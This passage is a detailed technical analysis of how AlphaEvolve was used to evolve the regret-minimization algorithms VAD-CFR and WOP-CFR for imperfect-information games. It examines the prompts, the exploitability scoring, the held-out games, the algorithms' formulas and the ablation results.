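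The instructions at the end of the prompt vary from round to round. AlphaEvolve draws them at random from alternatives that people wrote, which makes the model less likely to keep producing the same ideas. These are the settings for the PSRO search:

| Instruction | Chance |
|---|---|
| Combine the strengths of the programs shown | 25% |
| Suggest an unconventional change | 25% |
| Suggest a new idea | 25% |
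| Suggest a new idea inspired by expert knowledge of game theory, economics and related fields | 25% |
| Simplify the code instead of adding to it | 20% |
| Explain the problem and the reason for the change before writing any code | 50% |
| Implement everything in full, without placeholder comments | 50% |

Every prompt contains exactly one of the first four instructions. AlphaEvolve decides separately whether to include each of the other three, so there are 32 possible combinations. The CFR search used the same probabilities for unconventional changes, simplification and explanations.

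Only one prompt in five asked for simpler code, and three quarters of those first asked for a new idea or an unconventional change immediately beforehand. The scores did not reward simplicity either. AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade each program on a quality such as simplicity and use the grade as a score, but all the scores in this experiment measured exploitability. A change that added twenty lines and lowered exploitability very slightly therefore always counted as an improvement. This is probably one reason why the evolved algorithms contain parts that people could later remove.

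### The score

Li and colleagues chose four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. AlphaEvolve runs each program A on each game g for K iterations and computes the exploitability of the strategies A(g)ₖ that come out. K is 1,000 for CFR and 100 for PSRO. AlphaEvolve tries to raise scores rather than lower them, so the score on a game is the exploitability with a minus sign in front. The average over the four games is a fifth score:

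score on game g = −exploitability(A(g)ₖ)

average score = −(1/4) × Σ over g of exploitability(A(g)ₖ)

In each round, AlphaEvolve picks one of the five scores at random and favours parents that do well on it. If all five are equally likely, the parent is chosen for its performance in a single game in four rounds out of five. A program that is excellent at Goofspiel but poor at Leduc poker can therefore still pass on its code. Google DeepMind has found that using several scores often improves results even on the one that matters most. The company suggests that programs which excel in different ways tend to differ in structure, which gives the model a wider range of good examples.

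After the search, Li and colleagues chose which algorithms to report by their average score. This average uses the exploitabilities without rescaling them, so the game with the largest one affects it most. Suppose a program reaches 0.01 on Leduc poker and 0.000001 on each of the other three games. Cutting the three small values by a factor of a thousand would lower the average by about 0.03%, while cutting the Leduc value by a tenth would lower it by about 10%. The games' stakes also affect the average, because a player can lose 13 chips in one hand of Leduc poker, while a round of Liar's Dice is worth only 1.

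The paper's comparison graphs, however, use a logarithmic scale, on which the thousandfold improvement would look enormous and the 10% improvement would hardly show. The final selection therefore measured improvement rather differently from the graphs. Scoring each game separately reduces this problem during the search, because a program with a very precise result on Kuhn poker can still become a parent.

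A program always gets the same scores, because the algorithms use no random numbers and the evaluation goes through the entire game tree. This is useful in a search that compares many of them, because with noisy scores some programs would win by luck. A program may still do well because it happens to suit these four games.

Scoring can also fit a program to the length of the run, even though the prompt does not mention that CFR runs stop after 1,000 iterations. Li and colleagues point out this omission in the first version of their paper, in connection with VAD-CFR, which leaves the first 500 iterations out of its average. A program that left out the first 1,000 would have nothing to average, so it would score badly and seldom become a parent, while one that left out 500 could do well. After enough rounds, the surviving programs are likely to start averaging at a point that works for a run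 of 1,000 iterations.

The formula does not include running time, so two programs that produce equally good strategies after K iterations get the same score, even if one does ten times as much work in each iteration. This makes little difference in CFR, because most of the work is in going through the tree. It matters more in PSRO, where a class can run a long calculation every time the solver calls it.

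### The held-out games

Li and colleagues ran the finished algorithms on held-out games, which had played no part in the scores, because a good score on the training games could simply mean that the search had fitted the code to those games. The first version of the paper gives results for 11 games. The revised version gives results for 18, made up of the 4 training games and 14 held-out games. All the games run in OpenSpiel, a library of games and learning algorithms that Lanctot and others published in 2019.

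Four of the held-out games are larger copies of the training games, and these four are the ones in the main text of the revised version. Blotto and Battleship are new game families.

| Game | Training version | Larger held-out version |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3 players | 4 players |
| Leduc poker | 2 players | 3 players |
| Goofspiel | 4 cards | 5 cards |
| Liar's Dice | 5-sided dice | 6-sided dice |
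| Blotto | None | Held-out only |
| Battleship | None | Held-out only |

The larger versions can be several times the size of the originals. Kuhn poker with three players and four cards has 48 information sets, because the betting has 12 points where someone must act and that player can hold any of the four cards. With four players and five cards, there are 32 such points and 160 information sets. Liar's Dice with one die per player goes from 5,120 information sets with five-sided dice to 24,576 with six-sided dice.

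Adding a third player to Leduc poker makes the game larger and also removes CFR's guarantee of approaching an equilibrium. A rule that works with two players could therefore fail with three for reasons unrelated to the number of information sets. Five-sided and six-sided Liar's Dice, by contrast, have the same structure, so success on the six-sided version is weaker evidence that an algorithm works on new games.

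Blotto and Battleship are less like the games in the training set. In Blotto, each player makes only one decision, how to divide the troops, and both decide at the same time. In Battleship, the players place their ships in secret and then take turns shooting, so they learn about each other's ships gradually. The human-designed Predictive CFR+ was already far ahead of earlier algorithms in Battleship.

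Li and colleagues also tested the population methods on games with payoffs drawn at random from Gaussian and uniform distributions. These games have no card or dice structure for an algorithm to exploit, so they test a meta-solver on payoff tables unlike those of the training games.

The largest of the 18 games has only 347,810 information sets, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation in the revised version. Larger games usually require sampling or neural networks, which introduce errors into the regrets, and an algorithm that works well with exact regrets may not work well with these errors.

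### The division of work

People made many of the important decisions before AlphaEvolve changed any code. Li and colleagues chose the two families of algorithm, wrote the solvers and decided which parts the model could edit. They also chose the seeds, the wording of the prompts, the training games, exploitability as the measure and the number of iterations. The model wrote the new rules and their constants within those limits. People then chose the final algorithms by average score.

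Such decisions can make up much of the work in an AlphaEvolve project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used the agent for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months refining their goals. They often discovered a hidden constraint only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did without it.

Li and colleagues adjusted the training games between searches, as they describe in the first version of their paper. The early trial mentioned above used two-player Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and the same versions of Leduc poker and Goofspiel as the later search. It produced AOD-CFR, which also performed well and is more conventional than VAD-CFR. For the search that led to VAD-CFR, the team replaced two-player Kuhn poker with the three-player version and the four-sided dice with five-sided ones.

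Neither version of the paper reports how many programs AlphaEvolve tried or how much computing it used. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of replies from the language model, where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, and that using about 100 hours of computing on each program is feasible. Given these general figures, a search could use anything from a small to a very large amount of computing.

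It is also unclear how much the outcome depends on chance. The scores have no random error, but the model's replies and the choice of parents vary, so a second search with the same settings would produce different code. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that they analysed a single AlphaEvolve run. In its own tests of the agent, Google DeepMind ran each setting three times.

Other researchers could repeat the search to see whether features such as the 500-iteration delay turn up again. The prompts and their settings are in the appendix, the games are in a public library, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists several open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. A repeat with one of these systems would not be exact.

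## VAD-CFR: the evolved regret-minimization algorithm

AlphaEvolve produced VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR) by editing CFR+. The algorithm combines the existing techniques of discounting, prediction and delayed averaging with several adjustments that depend on how large the latest regrets are. It has sixteen constants, whereas Discounted CFR has three.

Li and colleagues print the complete source code, in which the first iteration is t = 0. The formulas are easier to compare with the human designs if the first iteration is t = 1.

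As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a player has three actions, A, B and C, at some information set, and the algorithm is in iteration 600. The accumulated regrets are 3, 1 and −2. The player currently chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the latest regrets are −0.05, 0.2 and −0.4.

### The volatility estimate

VAD-CFR first finds the largest of the latest regrets at the information set, ignoring signs:

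m = max over a of |rᵗ(I, a)|

It then updates a moving average E, which in the first iteration is just m, and converts it to a number V between 0 and 1:

E = 0.1 × m + 0.9 × (previous E)

V = min(E/2, 1)

In the example m is 0.4. If the previous E was 0.2, the new one is 0.22 and V is 0.11.

V, named the normalized volatility in the code, measures how big the regrets are, not how much they fluctuate. If the largest regret were exactly 1 in every iteration, V would be 0.5 even though nothing was fluctuating.

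The code stores the average E as a single number in the RegretAccumulator object. The solver passes the information set to this object at every call, which only makes sense if one object serves the whole game. All the information sets would then share one E, and each would overwrite it in turn. The natural design would be a separate E for each information set, so that E reflects what has happened there over the last ten or twenty iterations.

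With a factor of 0.9, the latest 22 updates account for about 90% of the average. Two-player Leduc poker has 936 information sets. If the solver updates each of them once per iteration, the value of E at any one depends almost entirely on the 20 or so information sets updated just before it in the same iteration, which may involve quite different cards and bets. E is therefore closer to an average over neighbouring parts of the game tree than to an average over time, although Li and colleagues describe this part of the algorithm as adjusting to the volatility of the game state.

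The class that computes the next strategy keeps a second copy of E with the same constants. The two copies have the same value as long as the solver visits the information sets in the same order for both classes.

V is often small because each counterfactual regret is multiplied by the probability that the deal and the other players' actions lead to the information set. In Liar's Dice with five-sided dice, a player has a one in five chance of rolling any particular number, and the game pays 1 or −1. No regret can therefore exceed 2/5, and V cannot exceed 0.2. In the Kuhn poker example with the queen, the regrets in the first iteration were 1/12 and −1/12, which on their own would give a V of about 0.04.

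### Discounting and adding regret

V lowers both of the exponents that control discounting:

α = 1.5 − 0.5 × V

β = −0.1 − 0.5 × V

The discount D uses them in the same way as Discounted CFR does:

- D = tᵅ / (tᵅ + 1) if the old total is zero or positive
- D = tᵝ / (tᵝ + 1) if the old total is negative

The new total is

Rᵗ(I, a) = max(D × Rᵗ⁻¹(I, a) + b × rᵗ(I, a), −20)

where b is 1.1 if the latest regret is positive and 1 otherwise.

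In the example, α is 1.445 and β is −0.155. The positive totals keep 99.99% of their value, while the negative one keeps 27%. Adding the latest regrets, with B's 0.2 boosted to 0.22, brings the totals to about 2.95, 1.22 and −0.94. Action C's negative regret has shrunk by more than half, even though C did badly again.

The base value of α is the 1.5 that Brown and Sandholm recommended for Discounted CFR. The change is in β, which was 0 and is now at most −0.1. According to the revised version of the paper, the language model thereby "pushes this to a mathematical extreme" and forgets negative regret almost at once. The table gives the share of an old negative total that survives one iteration under several rules. (The fourth row assumes a run of 1,000 iterations.)

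| Rule | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-CFR, lowest volatility (β = −0.1) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| VAD-CFR, highest volatility (β = −0.6) | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.016 |
| Discounted CFR (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discounted CFR with the schedule of Zhang and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.000000001 |
| CFR+ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At low volatility, which is the usual case in a game such as Liar's Dice, VAD-CFR differs only modestly from Discounted CFR. Near the end of a run, an old negative total falls below 1% of its original size after seven iterations of Discounted CFR and five of VAD-CFR. The human-designed schedule of Zhang and colleagues discounts negative regret far more heavily than either, and CFR+ has discarded it completely since 2014. VAD-CFR's discounting is therefore not "extreme" by comparison with human designs. Its β differs greatly from its α, but the same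 is true of the scheduled version of Discounted CFR.

High volatility makes the algorithm discount both positive and negative regret totals faster. When V is 1, α falls to 1, and a positive total loses 1% instead of 0.1% in iteration 100. The idea is presumably that large regrets mean the strategies are still changing a lot, which makes old information less useful.

None of the human designs in the comparison has anything like the 1.1 boost. Li and colleagues say it speeds up the accumulation of regret for promising actions that the player has seldom tried. It also makes the totals differ from the sums of the real regrets. If an action's regret alternates between 1 and −1, the action is on average no better or worse than the strategy in use, and ordinary CFR correctly keeps its total close to zero. With the boost, the total grows by 0.1 every two iterations before discounting.

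The floor at −20 is meant to stop an action from building up so much negative regret that it can't recover, but it has no effect in the training games. Because β is always negative, a negative total loses at least half its size in every iteration, so it can't grow beyond twice the largest single regret. In two-player Leduc poker, the results of a hand range from −13 to 13, and the chance of holding any particular card is 1/6. A single regret is therefore at most 26/6, or about 4.3, and no total can fall below about −8.7. The limits for three-player Kuhn poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice are closer to zero, so the floor could only have an effect in a game with higher stakes.

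### From regrets to the next strategy

VAD-CFR next makes a forecast Q for each action. It discounts the new total once more and adds part of the latest regret a second time:

w = (1 − 0.5 × V) / (1 + (t − 1)/100)

Q(a) = D × Rᵗ(I, a) + w × b × rᵗ(I, a)

D again depends on the sign, now that of the new total, and b is the same boost as before. The discounted predictive algorithm that Xu and colleagues published in 2024 also discounts the total a second time before adding its prediction, but it always adds the latest regret in full. In VAD-CFR, when volatility is low, the weight w starts at 1, falls to about 0.5 by iteration 100 and ends at 0.09 in iteration 1,000. High volatility can halve it. The algorithm therefore relies on prediction early on and increasingly behaves like an ordinary discounted algorithm. This could be a compromise between games such as Battleship, where human researchers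 had found that prediction helps greatly, and poker games, where it helps little or not at all.

Finally, the probability of each action is proportional to a power of its forecast:

σᵗ⁺¹(I, a) = max(Q(a), 0)^1.5 / Σ_c max(Q(c), 0)^1.5

If no forecast is positive, all actions have the same probability.

Regret matching in effect uses an exponent of 1, so forecasts of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. VAD-CFR raises the forecasts to the power 1.5, which turns them into about 5.2 and 1 and gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. With forecasts of 9 and 1, the larger probability is 0.90 under regret matching and 0.96 under VAD-CFR. Actions with equal forecasts still get equal probabilities.

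The algorithm can still reach a mixed strategy with the exponent, but the forecasts required for a given mix are different. For one action to have twice the probability of another, their forecasts must be in the ratio 2 to 1 under regret matching and about 1.59 to 1 under VAD-CFR.

In the running example, w is 0.135 and the forecasts are about 2.94, 1.25 and −0.31. The next strategy chooses A with probability 0.78 and B with probability 0.22. Regret matching on the same accumulated totals would have given 0.71 and 0.29. Action B gains a little from doing well in this iteration, but the exponent removes most of that gain.

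### The average strategy

For the first 500 iterations, the class that computes the average strategy does nothing. From iteration 501 onwards, it gives the current strategy at each information set the weight

t^γ × 1/(1 + m^1.5) × √(1 + m/2)

with γ = 2 + 1.5 × min(m/2, 1)

It also multiplies by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead to the information set, as CFR does. This class uses the latest m directly, without a moving average.

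If m is close to zero, the weight is just t². Brown and Sandholm had already found that CFR+ converges faster with t² than with t, and they used t² for CFR+ and its variants throughout their study, so this part of the rule was standard by 2018.

The other two factors have opposite effects on the weight of an iteration with large regrets. The first, which the code calls a stability factor, reduces it, and the square root increases it. A comment marks the square root as new, so it was probably added late to a program that already had the stability factor. Together the two factors make little difference unless m is large. Their product is 0.99 for m = 0.1 and 0.61 for m = 1.

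The change in γ matters much more, because t is already in the hundreds. In the example, m is 0.4, so γ is 2.3. The extra 0.3 multiplies the weight by 6.8, and the other two factors reduce this to about 6. In iteration 750, an m of 1 would make the weight almost 90 times what it would be with no regret. Overall, the weighting therefore favours strategies from iterations in which the player made large mistakes at that information set, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a stability factor. This probably did little harm in the training games, because late regrets tend to be small and an m of 0.01 changes the weight by only about 5% in total.

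The usual proof for the average strategy also does not apply to this rule. In CFR and the human-designed variants, an iteration has the same weight everywhere in the game, apart from the probability of the player's own actions. Playing the average strategy is then equivalent to picking one iteration at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and using its strategy for the whole game. The proof needs this equivalence, which no longer holds in VAD-CFR because the algorithm can weight an iteration heavily at one information set and lightly at another.

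Li and colleagues offer no convergence proof for any of their algorithms. Brown and Sandholm proved a bound for CFR+ with any weights that never decrease from one iteration to the next, but it does not apply to VAD-CFR, because VAD-CFR's weights can decrease and its regret rule differs from that of CFR+. Their bound is the original CFR bound multiplied by T × w_T / Σₜ wₜ, where T is the number of iterations and wₜ is the weight of iteration t. For 1,000 iterations, t² weights make the bound about 3.0 times as large as equal weights do. Leaving out the first 500 iterations increases this to about 3.4, so the delay raises the worst-case bound for CFR+ only slightly.

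### Unused limits and the size of payoffs

Several lines in the code can never have any effect. One keeps α from dropping below 0.1, but the formula never gives less than 1. Another keeps β from exceeding α, which it never does. A third stops the volatility adjustment from making w negative, but the adjustment can reduce w by at most half. The averaging class caps γ at 4, although the formula gives at most 3.5, and keeps the square-root factor above 0.1, although that factor is never below 1. Programmers often add such safeguards in case someone changes the constants later. Here they make the algorithm look more complicated than it is, and because they don't affect its performance, the search didn't select against them.

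More seriously, the constants make VAD-CFR depend on the units of a game's payoffs. If each chip in Kuhn poker is worth 100 points instead of 1, CFR, CFR+ and Discounted CFR produce exactly the same strategies as before, because they only use the proportions between regrets. But a regret of 1/12 becomes 8.3, far above the value of 2 at which VAD-CFR's volatility reaches its maximum. The algorithm then discounts differently, gives its predictions less weight and may reach the floor at −20. The constant of 2 suits small games that pay a few chips or a single point. For games with other stakes, a user would need to rescale the payoffs, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

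### An inaccurate summary in the first version

The first version of the paper contains both the full source code and a shorter listing that summarises it. They don't describe the same algorithm. The summary writes the discount as

(t/(t + 1)) raised to the power α or β

instead of tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1) or tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1). Discounted CFR uses the summary's kind of factor for its average strategy, so the summary may have confused the two rules.

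The two formulas look alike but have very different effects. For negative totals, the exponent is negative, and a fraction below 1 raised to a negative power is greater than 1. The summary's formula would therefore increase old negative regret by about 0.1% in iteration 100, whereas the real code removes more than 60% of it. The summary's formula would also shrink positive totals much too fast. Between iterations 100 and 1,000, at low volatility, it would leave about 3% of a positive total, while the real code leaves about 87%.

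The summary also differs from the source in how it smooths volatility, how it applies the prediction and how the size of the regrets affects the averaging weights. Anyone who reimplemented VAD-CFR from the summary would be testing a different algorithm. The revised version prints only the full source.

### Results

In the first version of the paper, VAD-CFR matched or beat the best human design on 10 of 11 games. The exception was four-player Kuhn poker, a held-out game.

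The revised version extends the test to 18 games. Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR with seven human designs, from the original CFR to HS-PCFR+(30). After 1,000 iterations, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 games and was in the top three on all 18. Four of the 18 were used for training, so it must have come first on at least 11 of the 14 held-out games.

The text does not say which three games it lost. Nor is there a table of final exploitabilities. The results appear as curves on a logarithmic scale, and the text describes only some of them:

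| Game | Role | VAD-CFR compared with the human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-player Kuhn poker | Training | Much lower exploitability than all of them |
| Two-player Leduc poker | Training | Converges faster than the discounted predictive algorithm and others |
| Goofspiel with four cards | Training | Converges faster than the discounted predictive algorithm and others |
| Three-player Leduc poker | Held-out | Falls below 0.001, while most of the others level off higher |
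| Liar's Dice with six-sided dice | Held-out | About the same as established designs such as Discounted CFR |

The result on three-player Leduc poker is the most surprising of these, because CFR is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium there and many of the human designs got stuck. An exploitability below 0.001 means that a player who changed strategy while the others kept theirs would gain, on average, less than a thousandth of a chip per hand. Li and colleagues do not explain why VAD-CFR gets closer to equilibrium than the other algorithms, and without a theory it isn't clear whether it would do so in other three-player games.

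In six-sided Liar's Dice, VAD-CFR only matches an algorithm from 2018, even though AlphaEvolve had scored programs on a smaller version of the same game.

Counting first places gives a tiny lead the same weight as a thousandfold lead. It also gives more weight to families with more games in the test set. Six of the 18 games are versions of Goofspiel and six are poker games, while Blotto and Battleship, the two families that the search never used, supply only three in total. Still, tuning on a few small games is normal in this field and can work well. Zhang and colleagues derived their schedules from three small games and report that the schedules carry over to 17 others, including large poker games, without further tuning.

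### Where the threshold of 500 came from

The 500-iteration delay is half the 1,000 iterations over which AlphaEvolve scored each program. The first version of the paper presents this as something of a coincidence because the prompt did not include the length of the run, but selecting programs by score could still have favoured that threshold.

A delay of about this length would help by excluding the early strategies from the average. With t² weights and no delay, the first 500 of 1,000 iterations make up 12.5% of the average. If the early strategies are poor and the later ones are very close to equilibrium, that share limits how low the exploitability can go. Running the algorithm for longer reduces the share slowly, and it would take 50,000 iterations to fall to one in a million. Designs with steeper weights have less to gain from a delay. The first half of the run makes up only 1.6% of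 the average with the t⁵ weights of Xu and colleagues, and less than a millionth with HS-PCFR+(30).

Leaving more than 500 iterations out of the average might remove more poor strategies, but it would also leave fewer to average, which matters if they are still oscillating around the equilibrium. The threshold of 500 looks more like a guess by the language model that scored well than the result of careful adjustment, because language models and people both tend to pick round numbers and half of a typical run is an obvious place to start. The paper doesn't report results for other thresholds, so the best value could be 300 or 700.

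The model's training data may also have included descriptions of such delays. According to the first version, standard CFR variants start averaging in the first iteration, but Tammelin had built a delay into CFR+. Tammelin also reported that the current strategy in CFR+ usually comes close to an equilibrium on its own, so averaging mainly speeds up convergence. Discarding the early strategies is safe in that situation.

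After the delay, Tammelin's weights climb steadily from 1, while VAD-CFR's weight jumps from zero to about 501², a quarter of its final value.

Because the threshold is a fixed number, VAD-CFR suits some run lengths better than others. A run stopped after 400 iterations has no average strategy, and after 600 iterations the average covers only the last 100. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the delay removes strategies that would have made up only about 0.01% of the average, and leaving out the first 5,000 iterations would probably work better. Li and colleagues tested VAD-CFR only at the run length for which the search had selected it. Starting the average halfway through any run would be a simple way to adapt the rule, but it requires fixing the total number of iterations in advance, as the schedules of Zhang and colleagues do.

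### AOD-CFR, from an earlier search

The number 500 also appears in AOD-CFR, the algorithm from the early trial that the first version of the paper describes in its appendix, where some settings change on schedules that last 500 iterations. AOD-CFR does not need to start averaging suddenly, because its averaging rule follows the human designs in giving later iterations more weight.

The two searches may have settled on the same number because a threshold near iteration 500 is useful in these games, but it could equally be a number the language model tends to produce. In one algorithm a gradual change ends at that iteration, while in the other averaging begins there. This difference makes it less likely that both searches discovered the same fact about the games.

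AOD-CFR, an earlier program, also uses moving averages, but it stores them separately for each information set. Each average therefore tracks changes over time at a single decision. The volatility estimate in VAD-CFR, the algorithm the paper features, seems to have been meant to do the same but apparently does not. A search that scores programs only on exploitability doesn't distinguish a sensible design from an odd one that scores well.

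AOD-CFR's four training games were on the whole easier than VAD-CFR's, and all were two-player zero-sum games, in which CFR is guaranteed to converge. The search for VAD-CFR included a three-player game, so it could select rules that happen to work without that guarantee. This may have contributed to VAD-CFR's good results on three-player Leduc poker, but the two algorithms differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether it did.

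The 14 held-out games in the revised version include two from the early trial, two-player Kuhn poker and four-sided Liar's Dice. The later search did not score programs on these two games, so it could not have fitted VAD-CFR to them directly. But the team had already seen evolved algorithms run on both before it chose the new training set, so the other 12 held-out games are a cleaner test.

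## Which parts of VAD-CFR matter, and the simpler WOP-CFR

VAD-CFR has sixteen constants and several rules that seem to do little or nothing. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues switched off its main parts one at a time to measure how much each contributes. The results led them to a shorter algorithm, Warm-started Optimistic Predictive CFR (WOP-CFR), which does somewhat better than VAD-CFR on the held-out games but worse on the four training games.

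### How to read the scores

For each removal test, which the paper calls an ablation, Li and colleagues compared the altered algorithm with VAD-CFR on every game after 1,000 iterations. The log-improvement score for a game is

score = log₁₀(exploitability of VAD-CFR) − log₁₀(exploitability of the altered algorithm)

A score of −1 means that the altered algorithm's strategies are ten times as exploitable as VAD-CFR's. A positive score means that the algorithm got better without the part. The ratio of the two exploitabilities is 10 raised to the negative of the score, so −2.003 means about 101 times the exploitability (10^2.003) and +0.119 means 0.76 times (10^−0.119), or 24% less.

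Li and colleagues combined the scores across games using the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose the scores on four games are 0.1, 0, −0.2 and −6. The interquartile mean is the average of 0 and −0.2, which is −0.1, while the ordinary mean is about −1.5. Dropping the extremes stops one game from dominating the result, but it also means the result doesn't reflect that game's extreme score at all.

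They calculated the mean separately for the 4 training games and the 14 held-out games. If removing a part worsens results a lot on the training games but only a little on the held-out games, the search probably fitted that part to the training games.

The training figure is an average over only two games, because the best and worst of the four are dropped, and the remaining two may differ from one removal to the next. The held-out figure covers about seven games, and the three Blotto and Battleship games could all be among those dropped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores mostly reflect new versions of familiar games.

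### Results of the removal tests

The table gives all the scores. After each one comes the altered algorithm's exploitability as a multiple of VAD-CFR's.

| Altered algorithm | 4 training games | 14 held-out games | All 18 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No volatility tracking | −0.842 (7.0) | −0.029 (1.07) | −0.120 (1.3) |
| No boost for positive regrets | −0.954 (9.0) | −0.204 (1.6) | −0.275 (1.9) |
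| No prediction and no exponent | −7.029 (11 million) | −0.905 (8.0) | −1.584 (38) |
| Same discount for positive and negative regret | −4.192 (16,000) | −1.065 (12) | −1.637 (43) |
| No warm start | −5.256 (180,000) | −2.003 (101) | −2.733 (541) |
| WOP-CFR | −0.802 (6.3) | +0.119 (0.76) | −0.073 (1.2) |

VAD-CFR is named for its volatility tracking, but removing it makes the strategies only about 7% more exploitable on the held-out games. This fits the code, where the volatility number is usually small and seems to mix information from unrelated parts of the game.

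On the training games, the same removal makes exploitability seven times as high, which may be a smaller difference than it sounds. Suppose an algorithm's exploitability falls exponentially from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰ over 1,000 iterations. It then falls by a factor of ten every 100 iterations, so an algorithm that is seven times as exploitable at the end is only about 84 iterations behind.

Li and colleagues describe the effects of volatility tracking and the boost on held-out games as marginal. That description is fair for volatility tracking, but removing the boost raises exploitability by 60%, a bigger change than the improvement they report for WOP-CFR.

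No test covers the adjustments in the averaging rule, which give an iteration more or less weight depending on the size of its regrets. The averaging class calculates these adjustments itself, so they apparently stayed on when Li and colleagues disabled volatility tracking elsewhere.

### Why the warm start helps

Li and colleagues use "warm start" to mean leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy. The term more often means starting a run from a strategy that is already good, which VAD-CFR does not do. Removing the warm start does the most damage on the held-out games, making the strategies about a hundred times as exploitable.

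Without the warm start, these iterations would make up an eighth of the average, which can easily produce a factor of a hundred. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a weighted average of strategies is at most the weighted average of their exploitabilities. Suppose the average strategy from the first half of the run has an exploitability of 0.008 and the one from the second half 0.00001. The limit for the whole run is

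0.125 × 0.008 + 0.875 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.001

and the real figure may be close to that. Dropping the first half brings it down to 0.00001. The better the late strategies are, the more the early ones hold back the result, so the warm start is most useful in an algorithm that converges fast.

The test shows that early strategies do a lot of harm in an average with t² weights. It does not show that leaving them out entirely is better than using steeper weights, such as the t⁵ of Xu and colleagues, because Li and colleagues did not try steeper weights in VAD-CFR. They also do not report how Discounted CFR or another human design performs when it leaves out its first 500 iterations, so it is hard to tell how much of VAD-CFR's lead comes from the warm start alone.

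### What the discounting test compares

The removal test changes VAD-CFR's exponent for negative regret from −0.1 to 1.5, the same as for positive regret. At iteration 100, accumulated negative regret then shrinks by 0.1% instead of about 61%.

Negative regret can therefore accumulate much as it does in the original CFR. An action with a regret of −0.05 in every iteration would reach VAD-CFR's floor of −20 after about 400 iterations. If it then became the best action, it could take hundreds more iterations to come back into use. CFR+ had already solved this problem, so the 12-fold increase in exploitability on the held-out games is not surprising.

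Li and colleagues conclude that the evolved exponent prevents this problem much faster than human-tuned versions of Discounted CFR do. But they did not test VAD-CFR with an exponent of 0, the value humans recommend.

Changing this exponent from 0 to −0.1 probably matters little, because even changing it to minus infinity usually gives similar results. Brown and Sandholm tried 0.5, 0 and minus infinity in Discounted CFR. The value of 0.5 did about as well as 0 in hold'em but noticeably worse in Goofspiel. Minus infinity, which wipes out negative totals at once, was generally as good as 0, apart from rare jumps in exploitability that took many iterations to recover from.

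### Prediction and the exponent of 1.5

The remaining test switches off two things together. It stops counting the latest regret a second time, and it changes the exponent that turns forecasts into probabilities from 1.5 to 1. What remains is ordinary regret matching. (VAD-CFR also discounts the totals a second time at this point, but this shrinks all the positive totals by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the probabilities.)

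Exploitability on the training games rose by a factor of about 11 million, the largest effect in the table. This implies that VAD-CFR gets very close to equilibrium in at least one of those games. Even if the altered algorithm's exploitability were as high as 1, VAD-CFR's would have to be below 0.0000001 in that game. Improvements beyond that level make no difference to anyone using the strategies.

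The effect on the held-out games was a factor of eight, the smallest effect among the three major removals. The effect could be larger in particular games, such as Battleship, which the interquartile mean may have excluded.

The test removes both features together, so it can't show how much each contributes. The human designs had shown that prediction alone can produce very large factors in some games, so it may account for most of the effect. The exponent could be important, useless or slightly harmful.

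### WOP-CFR in full

WOP-CFR keeps VAD-CFR's warm start, separate discounts, prediction and exponent of 1.5. It drops everything else, including the use of volatility, the boost to positive regrets and the floor under negative totals. It keeps seven of VAD-CFR's sixteen constants, with the same values.

With t = 1 for the first iteration, the discount for a regret total is

- D = t^1.5 / (t^1.5 + 1) if the total is zero or positive
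- D = t^−0.1 / (t^−0.1 + 1) if the total is negative

Each iteration updates the accumulated regret of every action and then computes a forecast Q:

Rᵗ(I, a) = D × Rᵗ⁻¹(I, a) + rᵗ(I, a)

Q(a) = D × Rᵗ(I, a) + rᵗ(I, a) / (1 + (t − 1)/100)

In the first line D depends on the sign of the old total, and in the second on the sign of the new one. The next strategy is

σᵗ⁺¹(I, a) = max(Q(a), 0)^1.5 / Σ_c max(Q(c), 0)^1.5

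with equal probabilities if no forecast is positive. The average strategy ignores the first 500 iterations and then gives iteration t a weight of t², multiplied as usual by the probability that the player's own actions lead to the information set. (These formulas follow the code. The formula in the paper's text has t/100 instead of (t − 1)/100, which makes almost no difference.)

In the earlier VAD-CFR example, the accumulated regrets for actions A, B and C in iteration 600 were 3, 1 and −2, and the latest regrets were −0.05, 0.2 and −0.4. With the same inputs, WOP-CFR's new totals are about 2.95, 1.20 and −1.09, and its forecasts are 2.94, 1.23 and −0.43. Its next strategy chooses A with probability 0.79 and B with probability 0.21, compared with 0.78 and 0.22 for VAD-CFR. The average strategy differs more, because WOP-CFR weights this iteration by t² alone, while VAD-CFR gives it about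 six times that weight.

WOP-CFR is shorter than VAD-CFR and avoids some of its design problems. It has no moving average for different information sets to overwrite. The weight of an iteration no longer depends on the regrets at each information set, which removes one obstacle to a convergence proof.

WOP-CFR also no longer depends on the units of the payoffs, so users can run it on high-stakes games without rescaling them. The paper does not mention this advantage, but it may be one reason the simpler algorithm does better on new games.

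### How WOP-CFR performs

Compared with the seven human designs, WOP-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games and was in the top three on all of them. VAD-CFR had the lowest on 15. WOP-CFR's exploitability was 24% lower than VAD-CFR's on the held-out games but about six times as high on the training games. WOP-CFR was clearly better than VAD-CFR on three-player Leduc poker and on the four-card version of Goofspiel in which players see only who won each round.

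An improvement of 24% is small for this field, where new algorithms often improve on earlier ones by several orders of magnitude. If exploitability falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations, VAD-CFR would need about 1,300 iterations to match WOP-CFR at 1,000. Over all 18 games together, WOP-CFR is slightly worse than VAD-CFR. The result supports using the simpler algorithm mainly because it performs almost as well.

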